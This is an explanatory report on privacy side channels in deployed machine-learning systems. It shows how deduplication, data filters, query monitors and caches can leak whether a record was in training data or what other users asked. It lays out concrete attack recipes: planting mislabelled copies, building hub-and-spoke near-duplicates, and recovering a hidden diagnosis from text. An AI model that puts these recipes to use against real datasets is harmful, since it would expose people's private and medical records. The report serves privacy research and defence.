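# How filters, deduplication and monitoring around deployed machine-learning models leak information

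## What are these components, and when does their behaviour count as a leak?

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function that a developer fits to examples, called the training data, and then runs on inputs from users. Companies seldom deploy the function by itself. Other software cleans the data before training and, once the model is in service, prepares each input, screens the answers, monitors for abuse, stores past computations and keeps records. Most research on privacy in machine learning has measured how much an outsider can learn about the training data by querying the model by itself. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) studies the surrounding software and shows that filters and monitors, some of which developers install to protect privacy, can leak far more than the model alone.

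In this report, the standalone model is the trained function by itself, and a system component is anything around it that acts on training data, inputs, outputs or queries.

### One record and one query

A hospital group might train a language model on its clinical letters and give the model to staff as a writing assistant. One of those letters might describe a patient with a rare disease.

The letter first passes through the data filter, which removes or alters records before training. The filter may drop outliers, or records that look like poisoning, which means planting chosen records in a training set to change the result or learn something from it. Very often it also deduplicates, or removes exact and near copies. *Deduplication-while-Training* (2026), which proposes a way to do this across many users' devices, calls deduplication crucial to the quality, privacy and economy of training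 language models. Debenedetti and colleagues list Gopher, LLaMA 2 and PaLM 2 among the models whose developers deduplicated the training data. So whether the letter stays in the training set can depend on what else is in the archive. Some developers keep private records out of training and use them only to pick useful public data. Even then, according to *Curation Leaks* (2026), the resulting model leaks information about which private records guided the choice.

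If the letter remains in the data, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words or single characters. The developer builds the list of possible tokens by running an algorithm over a body of text, and strings that recur often get a token of their own. Training then adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, until the model predicts the tokens of this letter and of all the others reasonably well.

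Months later a doctor types a request. A query monitor records it and compares it with earlier ones to block or flag queries that look like part of an attack. Some monitors pool the queries of all users, because an attacker can spread an attack over several accounts. The tokenizer then splits the request into tokens, and the system drops any beyond the model's maximum length. If an earlier prompt began with the same words, a prefix cache reuses the stored computations for them, so the answer starts sooner. An output filter inspects the model's text before the doctor sees it. One kind, the memorization filter, stops the model from emitting passages that occur in its training data or in a reference index. A log keeps the request and the answer, and analysts may later compute statistics from it.

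| Component | What its behaviour can depend on | What an outsider may notice |
|---|---|---|
| Data filter | Other records in the collected data | The model's low confidence on a record the outsider planted |
| Tokenizer | Frequent strings in the text behind its token list | How many tokens a given string takes up |
| Query monitor | Earlier queries, sometimes from all users | A rejection |
| Prefix cache | Recent prompts, if users share the cache | A faster reply |
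| Output filter | Text in the training data or an index | A blocked or altered answer |
| Log | Users' queries and the answers to them | Reports and statistics drawn from it |

Debenedetti and colleagues give a slightly shorter list, with four components: training data filters, input pre-processors such as tokenizers, output post-processors, and query filters. They leave out caches and logs, though their definition of a leak easily extends to both.

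### The definition, and why the leaks arise

Debenedetti and colleagues define a privacy side channel as any case where an attacker can probe the components to learn significantly more about the training set or users' queries than a similarly capable attacker could learn from a standalone model.

The qualification "similarly capable" fixes the baseline. Someone who can plant records in a training set already learns more from the standalone model than someone who can only query it, and only what they learn beyond that should count as a component's leak. For the same reason, the definition excludes changes to the training algorithm or training data, since these affect a standalone model too. "Significantly more" is looser, because the definition sets no threshold. In practice, a researcher has to run the best known attack on the standalone model, run the new attack on the whole system, and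 show a gap too large to attribute to noise.

A component can therefore treat different inputs differently without leaking anything private. A filter that blocks a fixed list of insults works the same way whatever the hospital's letters contain, so probing it reveals the list but nothing about any patient. A component can leak private data when it uses that data to make a decision whose effect an outsider can observe.

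Debenedetti and colleagues attribute the leak to dependency. A standalone model f handles each query separately, so a query x₁ has no effect on the output f(x₂). If a monitor with a shared memory is placed in front of the model, it may reject x₂ because somebody else sent x₁. A data filter creates the same kind of dependency upstream, where the presence of one person's record can decide whether another person's record reaches the model.

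Every output of a model depends on all the data it was trained on, which is why standalone models leak too. But training usually spreads the influence of one record thinly over the weights (odd and much-repeated records are the exception), whereas a single match can flip a filter from "allow" to "block". The most that a component's output can change when one record in its input changes is called its sensitivity. Debenedetti and colleagues describe the sensitivity of a memorization filter as unbounded.

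### What attackers are after, and what they can do

The training data are the classic target. An attacker may want to find out whether the letter about the rare disease was in the training set, or what it said. Other users' queries are a target only in the full system, because a standalone model with fixed weights does not store them. Any leak of queries therefore comes from the components around the model.

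Attackers may also want to learn the system's own internals, such as a secret token list or the threshold at which a filter fires. The definition above doesn't strictly cover these, since it mentions only training data and queries, but they still matter because attackers can often use them to get at that data. For example, an attacker who has worked out how similar two records must be before a data filter treats them as copies can write a record just similar enough to count as a copy.

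The weakest attacker can only send queries and read the replies. A stronger one can also poison the training set, which is realistic if the model is trained on scraped web pages or users' contributions, but much less so if it is trained on a closed hospital archive. Either attacker may also be able to time the replies, which requires only a clock. Timing matters most for caches, where a quick reply may be the only outward sign that someone else has sent a similar prompt.

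Debenedetti and colleagues also assume that attackers know which components are in use and how they work. They argue that configurations tend not to stay secret, and that developers mostly pick from a few standard tools, such as imagededup for images and DataTrove for text, which each offer only one or two usual methods. This assumption favours the attacker, but one of their attacks worked on GitHub Copilot, a commercial coding assistant whose filter has no public specification.

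### Older leaks of the same kind

Cryptographers had encountered this problem by 1998, when Bleichenbacher's *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS #1* considered a server that decrypts incoming messages and returns an error if the result is incorrectly formatted. Correctly formatted messages begin with two fixed bytes. The attacker intercepts the ciphertext of an unknown message m, chooses a number s, and multiplies the ciphertext by the encryption of s. Because of the algebra of RSA, the server decrypts this product to m times s (modulo the public key's modulus). If the server returns no error, the decrypted result must begin with the two fixed bytes, which confines m to certain ranges. Trying more values of s narrows these ranges until only one possible value of m remains. For a 1,024-bit key, Bleichenbacher expected the attack to take about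 2²⁰ (roughly a million) attempts, each giving one bit of information.

Four years later, Vaudenay's *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* described a similar attack on another family of ciphers, where the receiver checks the filler bytes that bring a message up to a full block. An attacker who can tell whether that check passed can decrypt an eight-byte block in about 1,024 attempts on average. The damage depended on how each protocol handled the error. In TLS, which secures web traffic, a padding error ended the session, so the attacker learned little. WTLS, a variant for mobile phones, sent its warning unencrypted and let the session continue. In both attacks, the leak came from an error message added around the cipher, not from a flaw in the cipher itself.

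The other precedent is deduplication in cloud storage. To save space and bandwidth, a service may keep one copy of a file that many customers upload. The customer's software first sends a short fingerprint of the file, and the server requests the full upload only if it has no copy. *Side Channels in Cloud Services* (Harnik, Pinkas and Shulman-Peleg, 2010) warned that doing this across users has serious consequences for privacy, because when the server declines the upload, the customer learns that someone has already stored that exact file. *Definitions for Plaintext-Existence Hiding in Cloud Storage* (Boyd, Davies and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an attacker who has the template of a colleague's employment contract and lacks only the salary. The attacker offers the server a version with each possible salary and sees which one it already has.

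In a follow-up, *Proofs of Ownership in Remote Storage Systems*, Halevi, Harnik and colleagues (2011) showed a worse leak, in which a person who had only a file's fingerprint could convince the service that they owned the file and then download all of it. The server can partly remedy the original leak by requesting a file a random number of times before it stops asking. Armknecht, Boyd and colleagues (2017), in *Side channels in deduplication*, proved that any such scheme must trade security against efficiency.

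Deduplication of training data is, in one respect, harder to exploit than deduplication on a storage server. Someone uploading a file to the server can learn directly whether it was deduplicated, but an attacker has to infer from the finished model what the training pipeline's filter removed.

The term "side channel" usually brings to mind physical signals. Researchers have recovered the weights or architecture of neural networks by measuring electromagnetic emissions, power consumption or patterns of memory access, and in one case they recovered users' inputs from power consumption. These attacks exploit the way hardware carries out a computation, and they need physical access to the machine or very fine measurements. The leaks that Debenedetti and colleagues study come instead from functions that somebody added on purpose, and an attacker can reach them through the ordinary interface.

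Timing attacks fall on both sides of this line. Bleichenbacher described a server that returns the same rejection in all cases but checks a signature only when the format is right, so a slower rejection reveals that the format was correct. He noted that this attack is much easier than Paul Kocher's earlier one, which measured timing differences between single multiplications. Kocher's attack is physical in the usual sense. Timing a server to see whether it ran an extra check, or a language model to see whether its cache had a match, is closer to reading an error message.

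### Membership inference

Most experiments in this field are forms of membership inference, deciding whether a given record was in a dataset, usually the training set. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) define it as a game in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. A challenger trains a model, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a record from the training set or a fresh one from the same source. The attacker has to say which it is.

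The simplest attack uses the loss, a number that is high when the model predicts a record badly. Training lowers the loss on the training records, so the attacker guesses that a record is a member of the training set whenever its loss is low. Carlini and colleagues tested this on an image classifier trained on 25,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The attack was right 60% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of members and non-members. On the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, which the attack rates as most likely to be members, it was right only 48% of the time, slightly worse than random guessing. On the 1% with the highest loss, it was right every time.

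The attack is therefore good at non-membership inference, deciding that a record was *not* in the dataset, and useless at the task people had built it for. This is because models make very few mistakes on their own training data. A bad mistake is therefore strong evidence that the record was absent, but a good prediction may just mean that the picture was easy. Many of the side channels that Debenedetti and colleagues describe exploit this by making the absence of one thing, such as a copy that the attacker planted and a filter deleted, prove the presence of another.

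Averages hide such differences, as Carlini and colleagues show with two hypothetical attacks. One identifies a known 0.1% of users perfectly and guesses at random on the rest, while the other is right with a probability of 50.05% on every user. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first is a privacy concern. Evaluations should instead report the true-positive rate (TPR), the share of real members that an attack finds, at a very low false-positive rate (FPR), the share of non-members that it wrongly labels as members.

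An example shows how low the FPR must be. Suppose an attacker has 10 million candidate records, of which 1,000 were in the training set, and a test with a TPR of 90%. The test finds 900 members. At an FPR of 1%, it also wrongly flags about 100,000 non-members, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged records is a member. At an FPR of 0.01%, it wrongly flags about 1,000, and nearly half of the flagged records are members. Reaching nine in ten would take an FPR of 0.001%. In laboratory tests, half of the candidates are usually members, so an attack can have respectable accuracy there even if its positive results are nearly worthless outside the laboratory, where members are much rarer.

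### Shadow models and LiRA

Better attacks account for some records being easier to predict than others. An attacker can train imitations of the target model to learn how a model's behaviour on a record depends on whether it trained on that record. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues introduced these imitations, called shadow models, in *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016). The attacker trains several shadow models on data like the target's, queries each one with its own training records and with others, and labels the outputs "in" or "out". The attacker then trains a classifier to tell the two apart and applies it to the target's outputs.

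The Likelihood Ratio Attack, or LiRA, from Carlini and colleagues, makes the comparison separately for each record:

1. The attacker trains N shadow models on random samples of similar data, half of them with the record in question and half without.
2. From each shadow model the attacker takes the confidence p in the record's correct label and converts it to log(p / (1 − p)). Raw confidences bunch up near 0 and 1, and the conversion spreads them into something close to a bell curve.
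3. The attacker fits one bell curve to the "in" values and another to the "out" values.
4. The attacker queries the target model once, converts its confidence in the same way, and divides the height of the "in" curve at that value by the height of the "out" curve.

If the ratio exceeds a threshold, the attacker declares the record a member. A higher threshold produces fewer false positives. Suppose the "in" curve centres on 5 and the "out" curve on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A target confidence of 99% converts to about 4.6, which gives a ratio of about 27 in favour of membership. For an easy picture whose curves both centre on 5, the same confidence would give no evidence about membership. The simple loss attack cannot distinguish these two cases.

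With 256 shadow models and an FPR of 0.1%, LiRA found 8.4% of members on CIFAR-10 and 27.6% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with more categories. On WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia text, it found 1.4%. The loss attack found 0.1% on the text and none on the pictures. The two attacks were closer in average accuracy on CIFAR-10, with 63.8% for LiRA and 59.4% for the loss attack. A side channel has to beat baseline LiRA results like these.

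LiRA usually takes dozens of shadow models, which *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) calls prohibitive for large architectures or datasets. An offline variant uses only shadow models trained ahead of time without the record, so it needs only the "out" curve. Carlini and colleagues found that at an FPR of 0.1% its TPR was at most 20% lower. A later method, RMIA, needs fewer shadow models because it compares the record with many others from the same population. In tests on language models, *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) found LiRA stronger when many shadow models are available and RMIA possibly the better choice with about sixteen. A developer who wants only a rough warning can skip the attack and compare the model's loss on test data with its loss on training data. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference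 Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that the ratio of test loss to training loss closely tracks LiRA's success.

### Differential privacy

Beating today's attacks is no guarantee against tomorrow's. Differential privacy (DP), which goes back to work by Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith in 2006, offers a bound that holds against every attack. Take a randomised procedure M, for example a training algorithm with random noise in it, and any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record. M is differentially private with parameters ε (epsilon) and δ (delta) if, for every set S of possible results,

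Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Epsilon (ε) limits how much one record can change the probability of any result. The limit is a factor of about 2.7 when ε is 1 and nearly 3,000 when ε is 8. Delta is a small probability added to that limit, often about one in 100,000.

The formula limits the TPR of any membership inference attack on the output of M to e^ε times its FPR, plus δ. With ε at 1 and an FPR of 0.1%, an attack can find at most about 0.27% of members. LiRA found 8.4% at the same FPR on the unprotected CIFAR-10 model.

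A developer reaches such a bound by estimating the sensitivity of a procedure and adding enough random noise to mask it. The sensitivity of a whole training run is hard to estimate, so the usual algorithm, DP-SGD, works one step at a time. It limits how far any single example can move the weights in that step, adds noise, and sums the privacy loss over all the steps. The D in the formula is then the dataset that enters DP-SGD. If a data filter runs first, D is the filtered dataset, and two datasets that differed in one record before filtering may differ in many afterwards.

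## How can removing duplicates reveal who is in the training data?

Web text contains many duplicates. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found one 61-word sentence about wedding designs 61,036 times in C4, a widely used collection of web pages. Near-copies made up 3% of the documents in C4 and almost 14% of those in RealNews, a collection of news articles, although the makers of both had already tried to remove duplicates.

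A model trained on many copies of the same passage learns to reproduce it. In one study, models writing without a prompt copied more than 1% of their output word for word from the training data, and deduplication cut that about tenfold. It also made the datasets up to 19% smaller, so training cost less, and the models predicted new text at least as well as before. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) reports that a model trained on ordinary data regenerated 1,427,212 training sequences, while one trained on deduplicated data regenerated 68,090, about 21 times fewer.

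Developers therefore have good reason to think of deduplication as a privacy measure. But it also makes whether one record is kept depend on whether another is present, and an attacker can exploit that dependence.

### Four ways to deduplicate

A deduplication tool can look for exact or approximate copies. To find exact copies, Lee and colleagues search for runs of at least 50 tokens that occur in more than one document. They take every stretch of text that runs from some point in the corpus to its end and sort these alphabetically, which puts repeated passages next to each other. To find approximate copies, they compare the sets of five-token sequences in two documents. They count the documents as duplicates if the sets overlap enough and few edits would turn one document into the other.

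Image deduplication tools usually compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from pictures so that similar pictures get similar lists. They measure the cosine similarity of two embeddings, which is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. They treat two pictures as duplicates if their similarity reaches a threshold. The default threshold in the open-source library imagededup is 0.9, according to its documentation page, idealo's *CNN*.

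Once the tool finds a group of duplicates, it can either "delete all" or "delete all but one". Debenedetti and colleagues note that developers have used both methods and that "delete all" is simpler to implement, although keeping one copy may seem more natural. The *Image Deduplication Plugin*, a community add-on for Voxel51's dataset tool FiftyOne, offers both options. Each method can be combined with exact or approximate matching, which gives four variants, and the best attack differs between them.

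### A planted copy that disappears

Suppose an attacker has a photograph of a cat and wants to know whether a developer collected it for an image classifier. The developer uses exact matching and delete all. The attack by Debenedetti and colleagues then goes as follows:

1. The attacker plants an exact copy of the photograph in the data, labelled "truck".
2. The developer deduplicates the pictures without regard to their labels. If the original is there, the tool deletes both copies. If it isn't, the planted copy has no partner and stays.
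3. The developer trains the model on what is left.
4. The attacker shows the model the photograph and reads off its confidence in "truck".

A model will give "truck" a noticeable probability only if it trained on the planted copy, because nothing else suggests that this cat is a truck. So if the model's confidence in "truck" is very low, the planted copy was removed, and the original must have been in the collected data.

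The wrong label makes the answer easy to read. If the attacker had labelled the planted cat correctly, a good classifier would recognise it whether or not it had trained on the copy. The attack also replaces a hard task, inferring whether the model trained on this ordinary cat, with the much easier one of non-membership inference on a very odd record.

The model never trains on the original photograph in this scenario, because either the developer didn't have it or the tool deleted it. A perfect membership inference attack on the model alone would correctly classify the photograph as absent from the filtered training set, but the side channel reveals that the developer had collected it.

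Keeping one copy at random and deleting the rest weakens the attack. When the original is present, the planted copy survives half the time, and the attacker then wrongly concludes that the original is absent. The protection comes entirely from the random choice. If the tool always kept the copy collected first, an attacker who planted a later one would lose it whenever the original was present, and so learn whether it was there. If the tool always kept the newest copy, the planted one would always survive and reveal nothing, but anyone could then replace other people's records with mislabelled ones.

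### Hub and spokes

Planting eight identical copies to get a stronger signal backfires, because they are duplicates of one another and the tool removes them whether or not the target is in the training data. Approximate matching lets the attacker avoid this problem. Debenedetti and colleagues construct pictures that are each a near-duplicate of the target but not of each other, a pattern they call "hub-and-spoke", with the target as the hub.

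The geometry is simple. Rotate the embeddings so that the target lies along the first axis, and let α be the threshold. Spoke number i gets the embedding

eᵢ = (α, 0, …, 0, √(1 − α²), 0, …, 0),

where the second non-zero entry stands in a different place for each spoke. With α = 0.9, √(1 − 0.81) is about 0.436, so the first few look like this:

- target: (1, 0, 0, 0, …)
- spoke 1: (0.9, 0.436, 0, 0, …)
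- spoke 2: (0.9, 0, 0.436, 0, …)

All of these vectors have length 1, so the cosine similarity of any two is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The target and a spoke have a similarity of 1 × 0.9 = 0.9, which reaches the threshold, while two spokes have a similarity of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is below it. Each spoke needs its own axis besides the target's, so embeddings with d entries allow up to d − 1 spokes.

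If the target is absent, no two planted pictures match, so all eight stay. If it is present, all eight match it, and the nine pictures form one group. Deduplication then removes all nine if it deletes the whole group, or leaves one picture if it deletes all but one. The attacker only has to distinguish a model trained on eight planted pictures from one trained on one or none.

The attacker still needs pictures with these embeddings. Debenedetti and colleagues make them by gradient descent, changing the pixels over 1,000 small steps until the embedding is close to the target. They also stamp the same checkerboard pattern into the corner of every spoke so that the model learns the wrong label more easily. Without the pattern, the attack was clearly weaker.

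If the tool deletes all but one picture in each group, the construction also depends on how the tool forms those groups. Lee and colleagues link every matching pair and treat all linked documents as one cluster, which is what the attacker wants. Another tool might go through the pictures in order and delete the duplicates of each one it keeps. If it came to a spoke first, it would delete the target and then have no reason to delete the other seven spokes. This was not an obstacle in the experiments by Debenedetti and colleagues, where only one picture survived on average when the target was present.

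### The experiment on CIFAR-10

Debenedetti and colleagues tested the attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers. They picked 250 target pictures at random, made between one and eight duplicates of each, and built training sets from a random half of CIFAR-10 plus the duplicates. They deduplicated with imagededup at its default settings and trained for 100 epochs (passes through the data). To interpret the results, they adapted LiRA to test for all of a target's planted pictures at once, using bell curves with one dimension per picture.

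They compared their attack with ordinary LiRA, which plants nothing, and with the earlier poisoning attack in *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022). *Truth Serum* also plants mislabelled copies of the target, but for a different reason. A model trained on several copies of a ship labelled as something else treats the correctly labelled ship as an outlier, and outliers have a large influence on a model. For one ship in CIFAR-10, the model's confidence in the right label was between 99.99% and 100% when the picture was in the training set and between 99.98% and 100% when it wasn't, so the two cases were indistinguishable. With 16 mislabelled copies, confidence was between 0.4% and 28.5% when the picture was in the training set and between 0% and 2.4% when it wasn't, so any confidence above 2.4% meant that the picture was in the set.

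The table gives the TPR of each attack, with the number of planted pictures per target in brackets.

| Deduplication | Attack | TPR at 0.1% FPR | TPR at 0.01% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | LiRA | 6.2% | 2.6% |
| None | Truth Serum (1) | 18.0% | 4.0% |
| None | Truth Serum (8) | 30.5% | 6.3% |
| Delete all, exact or approximate | LiRA | 6.2% | 2.7% |
| Delete all, exact or approximate | Truth Serum (1) | 89.8% | 79.3% |
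| Delete all, exact or approximate | Truth Serum (more than 1) | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Delete all, exact or approximate | Side channel (1) | 99.6% | 98.0% |
| Exact, delete all but one | LiRA | 6.2% | 2.7% |
| Exact, delete all but one | Truth Serum (1) | 41.6% | 31.8% |
| Exact, delete all but one | Truth Serum (more than 1) | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| Exact, delete all but one | Side channel (1) | 45.6% | 40.9% |
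| Approximate, delete all but one | LiRA | 6.5% | 2.9% |
| Approximate, delete all but one | Truth Serum (more than 1) | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Approximate, delete all but one | Side channel (8) | 96.0% | 90.4% |

With delete all, planting one picture lets an attacker identify 98.0% of members while wrongly flagging one non-member in 10,000. LiRA identifies 2.7% of members at the same error rate. With exact matching and delete all but one, the side channel identifies fewer than 50% of members, the limit set by the random choice of which copy to keep. Using eight spokes raises this to 90.4%.

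Truth Serum does surprisingly well against delete all when it plants one copy. It wasn't designed to exploit the side channel, but it benefits because its one copy is also deleted when the target is present. However, it queries the model on the correct label, and the correctly labelled target is never in the training set after deduplication. Querying the wrong label instead raises the TPR from 79.3% to 98.0%. With several identical copies, Truth Serum's performance collapses for the reason given above.

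One baseline may be too low. Without deduplication, Tramèr and colleagues had reported a TPR of 59% at 0.1% FPR with eight planted copies, about twice what Debenedetti and colleagues measured for the same attack in their own setup. The side channel's TPRs of 99.6% and 96.0% at that FPR are well above both results.

LiRA's results hardly change with the type of deduplication. Most of these pictures presumably had no copies, so deduplication did not protect them from an ordinary attack, and it exposed them almost completely to an attacker who could plant data in the training set.

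### An attacker who doesn't know the settings

So far we have assumed that the attacker knows which variant the developer uses. An attacker who doesn't know can plant one mislabelled exact copy. Debenedetti and colleagues note that this is the best choice for three of the four variants. For the fourth, approximate matching with "delete all but one", it works as well as it does for exact matching, with a true-positive rate of 40.9% at a false-positive rate of 0.01%.

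To do better in the fourth case, the attacker has to guess the threshold. Spokes built with a similarity of s to the target have a similarity of s² to each other, so the attack works if the real threshold is above s² and no higher than s. For example, spokes built with a similarity of 0.9 work for any threshold above 0.81 and no higher than 0.9. If the threshold is higher than s, the spokes don't match the target and all of them stay. If it is s² or lower, the spokes match each other and the tool removes them every time.

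A developer might try to exploit this by drawing the threshold at random. Debenedetti and colleagues tested thresholds up to 2% away from the attacker's guess. On average, six of the eight spokes survived when the target was absent and one survived when it was present, so the two cases were still easy to tell apart. They conclude that a random threshold is no defence. They also doubt that anyone would set the threshold below 0.8, because the tool would start deleting pictures that merely look alike.

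This is convincing for thresholds up to 0.9, since spokes built for 0.9 cover nearly the whole plausible range. Closer to 1, the range they cover is narrow. Spokes built for 0.99 work only between about 0.98 and 0.99, so a developer who picked a threshold at random between 0.9 and 0.99 would often avoid the attack, but would leave more near-copies in the data. Even that developer has no protection against the single exact copy, which matches the target at every threshold because its similarity is 1.

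The attacker can also guess the deduplication threshold by trying several values on similar data and choosing the one that best separates real duplicates from different pictures. If a developer uses the same procedure for successive datasets, the attacker can plant pairs of dummy pictures with varying similarity in one dataset, see which pairs disappear, and use the inferred threshold to attack the next model.

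Even so, the assumption that developers all use much the same tool with the same defaults is somewhat doubtful. An example in the documentation of NeMo Curator, NVIDIA's data-cleaning toolkit, sorts images into 100 clusters and then applies a setting of 0.01, where lower values are stricter. If that setting is the permitted distance from a perfect match, the similarity threshold is 0.99, and spokes built for imagededup's threshold of 0.9 would not be similar enough to the target to be removed. If the tool compares images only within a cluster, it would also keep spokes that fall in a different cluster from the target.

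### Reading a hidden word out of a text

Debenedetti and colleagues describe an attack on text data that reveals more than whether a record was in the training set. An attacker who already knows the surrounding text can recover a missing word in a record, such as the diagnosis on a standard hospital form.

Suppose the tool cuts out any run of three tokens that occurs more than once, and that each word is one token. The attacker knows that the data contain the line "Lindqvist diagnosis ___ ward seven" and wants to fill in the blank. For each possible diagnosis the attacker picks two unrelated marker words, say "violet" and "anchor" for asthma, and "copper" and "lantern" for diabetes. The attacker then plants three strings for asthma:

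| Planted string | What remains if the form says "asthma" |
|---|---|
| violet Lindqvist diagnosis asthma anchor | violet anchor |
| violet diagnosis asthma ward anchor | violet anchor |
| violet asthma ward seven anchor | violet anchor |

The three strings for diabetes are built the same way, with "diabetes" in the middle and "copper" and "lantern" at the ends. No run of three tokens occurs in two of the planted strings, so the tool removes nothing from them on their own. But if the form contains "asthma", the middle of each asthma string also occurs in the form. The tool cuts it out, leaving "violet" and "anchor" side by side. This pair now occurs three times, but the tool keeps it because it is only two tokens long.

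After training, the attacker measures the model's loss on "violet anchor" and on "copper lantern". All four words appeared equally often in the training data, but only one pair appeared side by side, so that pair should have the lower loss.

With the usual run length of 50, the attacker has to know the 49 tokens on each side of the blank and plant 50 strings for each candidate, so testing 20 possible diagnoses would take 1,000 strings. The text around the blank also has to be specific to one person. In the example, "asthma ward seven" might occur in another patient's form, and the third string would then collapse regardless of Lindqvist's diagnosis. The attacker would then have to rely on the strings that include the name.

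The attack also works only if the tool cuts the repeated passage out of the planted strings, and sources differ on what tools remove. According to Lee and colleagues, their method removes the passage "from one of them", which might be the hospital's form rather than a planted string. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) says of the same dataset that the tool deleted any 50-token string that occurred more than once. According to the documentation of text-dedup, an open-source tool, the output is the original documents with the duplicated substrings removed, though the cuts at the boundaries are imperfect.

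Debenedetti and colleagues report experiments on the deduplication attack only for images, not for text. Other work suggests that the text attack's last step, reading the answer from the model, is plausible. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) planted artificial 100-token sequences in 100 books and fine-tuned (further trained) a 1.3-billion-parameter language model on those books. They measured membership inference by AUC, the probability that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, where 0.5 is guessing. The AUC was 0.59 when a sequence appeared once and 0.90 when it appeared ten times. In the text attack, the right pair of markers could occur up to 50 times, but a developer who trains a large model from scratch mixes them into far more text than 100 books.

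### How much the attack assumes

The attacker has to get records into the training data, which on the open web only requires publishing a page. Shilov and colleagues use the same access for a benign purpose. Their sequences are "copyright traps", which authors can hide in their own pages to find out later whether a developer trained on them. Even hospital records may be vulnerable if several hospitals pool them, a case that Tramèr and colleagues discuss for their own attack. An attacker who already knows of a near-duplicate in the data doesn't need to plant anything, but is limited to the signal that record gives.

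The attacker also needs the target or a close copy of it. Exact matching requires a perfect copy, so a photograph that a website has recompressed would not work. Each target needs its own planted record, so the attack suits someone with a particular person or document in mind and can't search through millions of candidates as LiRA can.

Any other copy of the target can also cause the planted record to be removed, so the attacker learns only whether the target or a near-copy of it was in the data. This rarely caused errors on CIFAR-10, as the low false positive rate shows. Such errors would be more common in a collection like RealNews, though an attacker interested in an article's content may not care which copy the developer had.

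Debenedetti and colleagues also assume that the developer trains on everything that survives deduplication. If the developer trains on a random half, a single planted copy is missing by chance half the time, and the attack fails. The researchers expect the attack with several near-duplicates to become only slightly weaker, but don't report a test. That seems right if the developer drops only a little data. With a tenth dropped, the chance of losing all eight spokes by accident is one in 100 million. With half dropped, it is one in 256, or about 0.4%, which is far above an FPR of 0.01%. The attacker would need at least 14 spokes to get back below 0.01%, and more under the delete-all-but-one rule.

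Finding the planted records by hand in a web-scale dataset is impractical. An automatic filter could search for identical pictures with different labels, but Debenedetti and colleagues argue that this would again make the decision about one record depend on another. A deduplication tool that treated identical pictures with different labels as different records would prevent the attack that uses a mislabelled copy, but it would leave genuine duplicates with inconsistent labels in the data.

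The size of the model probably matters too. The model doesn't affect whether the tool deletes the planted record, but the attacker's ability to notice the deletion depends on how well the model memorises a handful of odd records. The only measurements come from small classifiers trained on about 25,000 pictures. As of late 2026, there appears to be no published replication on a larger model or by an independent group.

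### Why developers should deduplicate anyway

Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend deduplication because they consider the privacy risks of repeated data too serious to accept. They also argue that training with differential privacy needs deduplicated data, because the protection weakens exponentially with the number of copies of a record.

The two risks affect different people. Without deduplication, anyone who can query a language model may get it to reproduce text that occurs many times in the training data, without preparing anything in advance. Deduplication lets an attacker who has prepared in advance find out whether a chosen record was in the data. The first risk is clearly worse for a model trained on the open web, where being in the data is seldom a secret. The second could be worse for a classifier trained on the patients of one clinic if outsiders can contribute data, because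 membership reveals an illness and few records repeat.

Deduplication also protects less than the headline figures suggest. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* found that models trained on deduplicated data memorise less overall, but suggests that any method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes of text will probably miss some copies. When Shilov and colleagues replaced 4 of the 100 tokens in each repetition of a planted sequence, the AUC of membership inference fell only from 0.90 to 0.87. With the replacements spread evenly, no two versions are likely to share a run of 50 tokens, so exact matching would miss them. In The Pile, a large public text collection, almost 30% of the duplicated sequences they examined had at least one such near-copy. A developer who chooses exact matching to avoid the hub-and-spoke attack therefore gives up some of the protection that deduplication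 can provide.

### Attempts at private deduplication

An ideal method would remove duplicates without letting any one record determine whether many others are deleted. Hu, Sanyal and Schölkopf (2024), in *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing*, calculate how much a single record can change the result of approximate deduplication. This depends on the size of the largest group of near-duplicates, which they expect to be small in realistic data. The worst case they describe is the hub-and-spoke layout, in which adding one record makes the tool delete all the others.

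Hu and colleagues call such datasets pathological and of little practical interest, and suggest that a system could refuse to process them, as long as it decides whether to refuse in a differentially private way. However, an attacker can produce a pathological dataset on purpose, so protection against such an attacker would depend on the refusal. They give the algorithm for a different preprocessing step, principal component analysis, and say that the same approach works for others.

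More recent work mostly deals with other threats. *Data Duplication* (2025) also uses crafted near-duplicates, but to sabotage machine unlearning, the removal of a record's influence from a trained model. Its near-duplicates have features similar to the original's when processed by a model, but look as different as possible to a person. The same method might help hub-and-spoke pictures get past a human reviewer.

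*Deduplication-while-Training* addresses federated learning, where many clients train a shared model and keep their data on their own devices. Its system, DwT-FL, finds records that several clients hold without showing the records to anyone:

1. The client computes a hash H(m), a short fingerprint of the record m, and raises it to a random power r to disguise it.
2. A key server raises the result to a secret power k and sends it back.
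3. The client undoes its own r, which leaves the tag H(m)ᵏ. The key server has never seen the hash, and nobody can compute the tag without the server's help.
4. A second server compares the tags from all clients. It lets one client train on each record and tells the other holders that the record is a duplicate.

This hides the content from both servers, as long as they don't collude. But in the fourth step, a client learns that somebody else holds the same record. A dishonest client could fill in a hospital form with each possible diagnosis, request a tag for each version, and see which one comes back as a duplicate, much as the attacker in the cloud-storage example did with salaries. The client could do this before a model is trained. *Deduplication-while-Training* excludes this attack from its threat model by assuming that clients are honest.

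## What do poisoning defences, data curation and tokenizers reveal about the data that shaped them?

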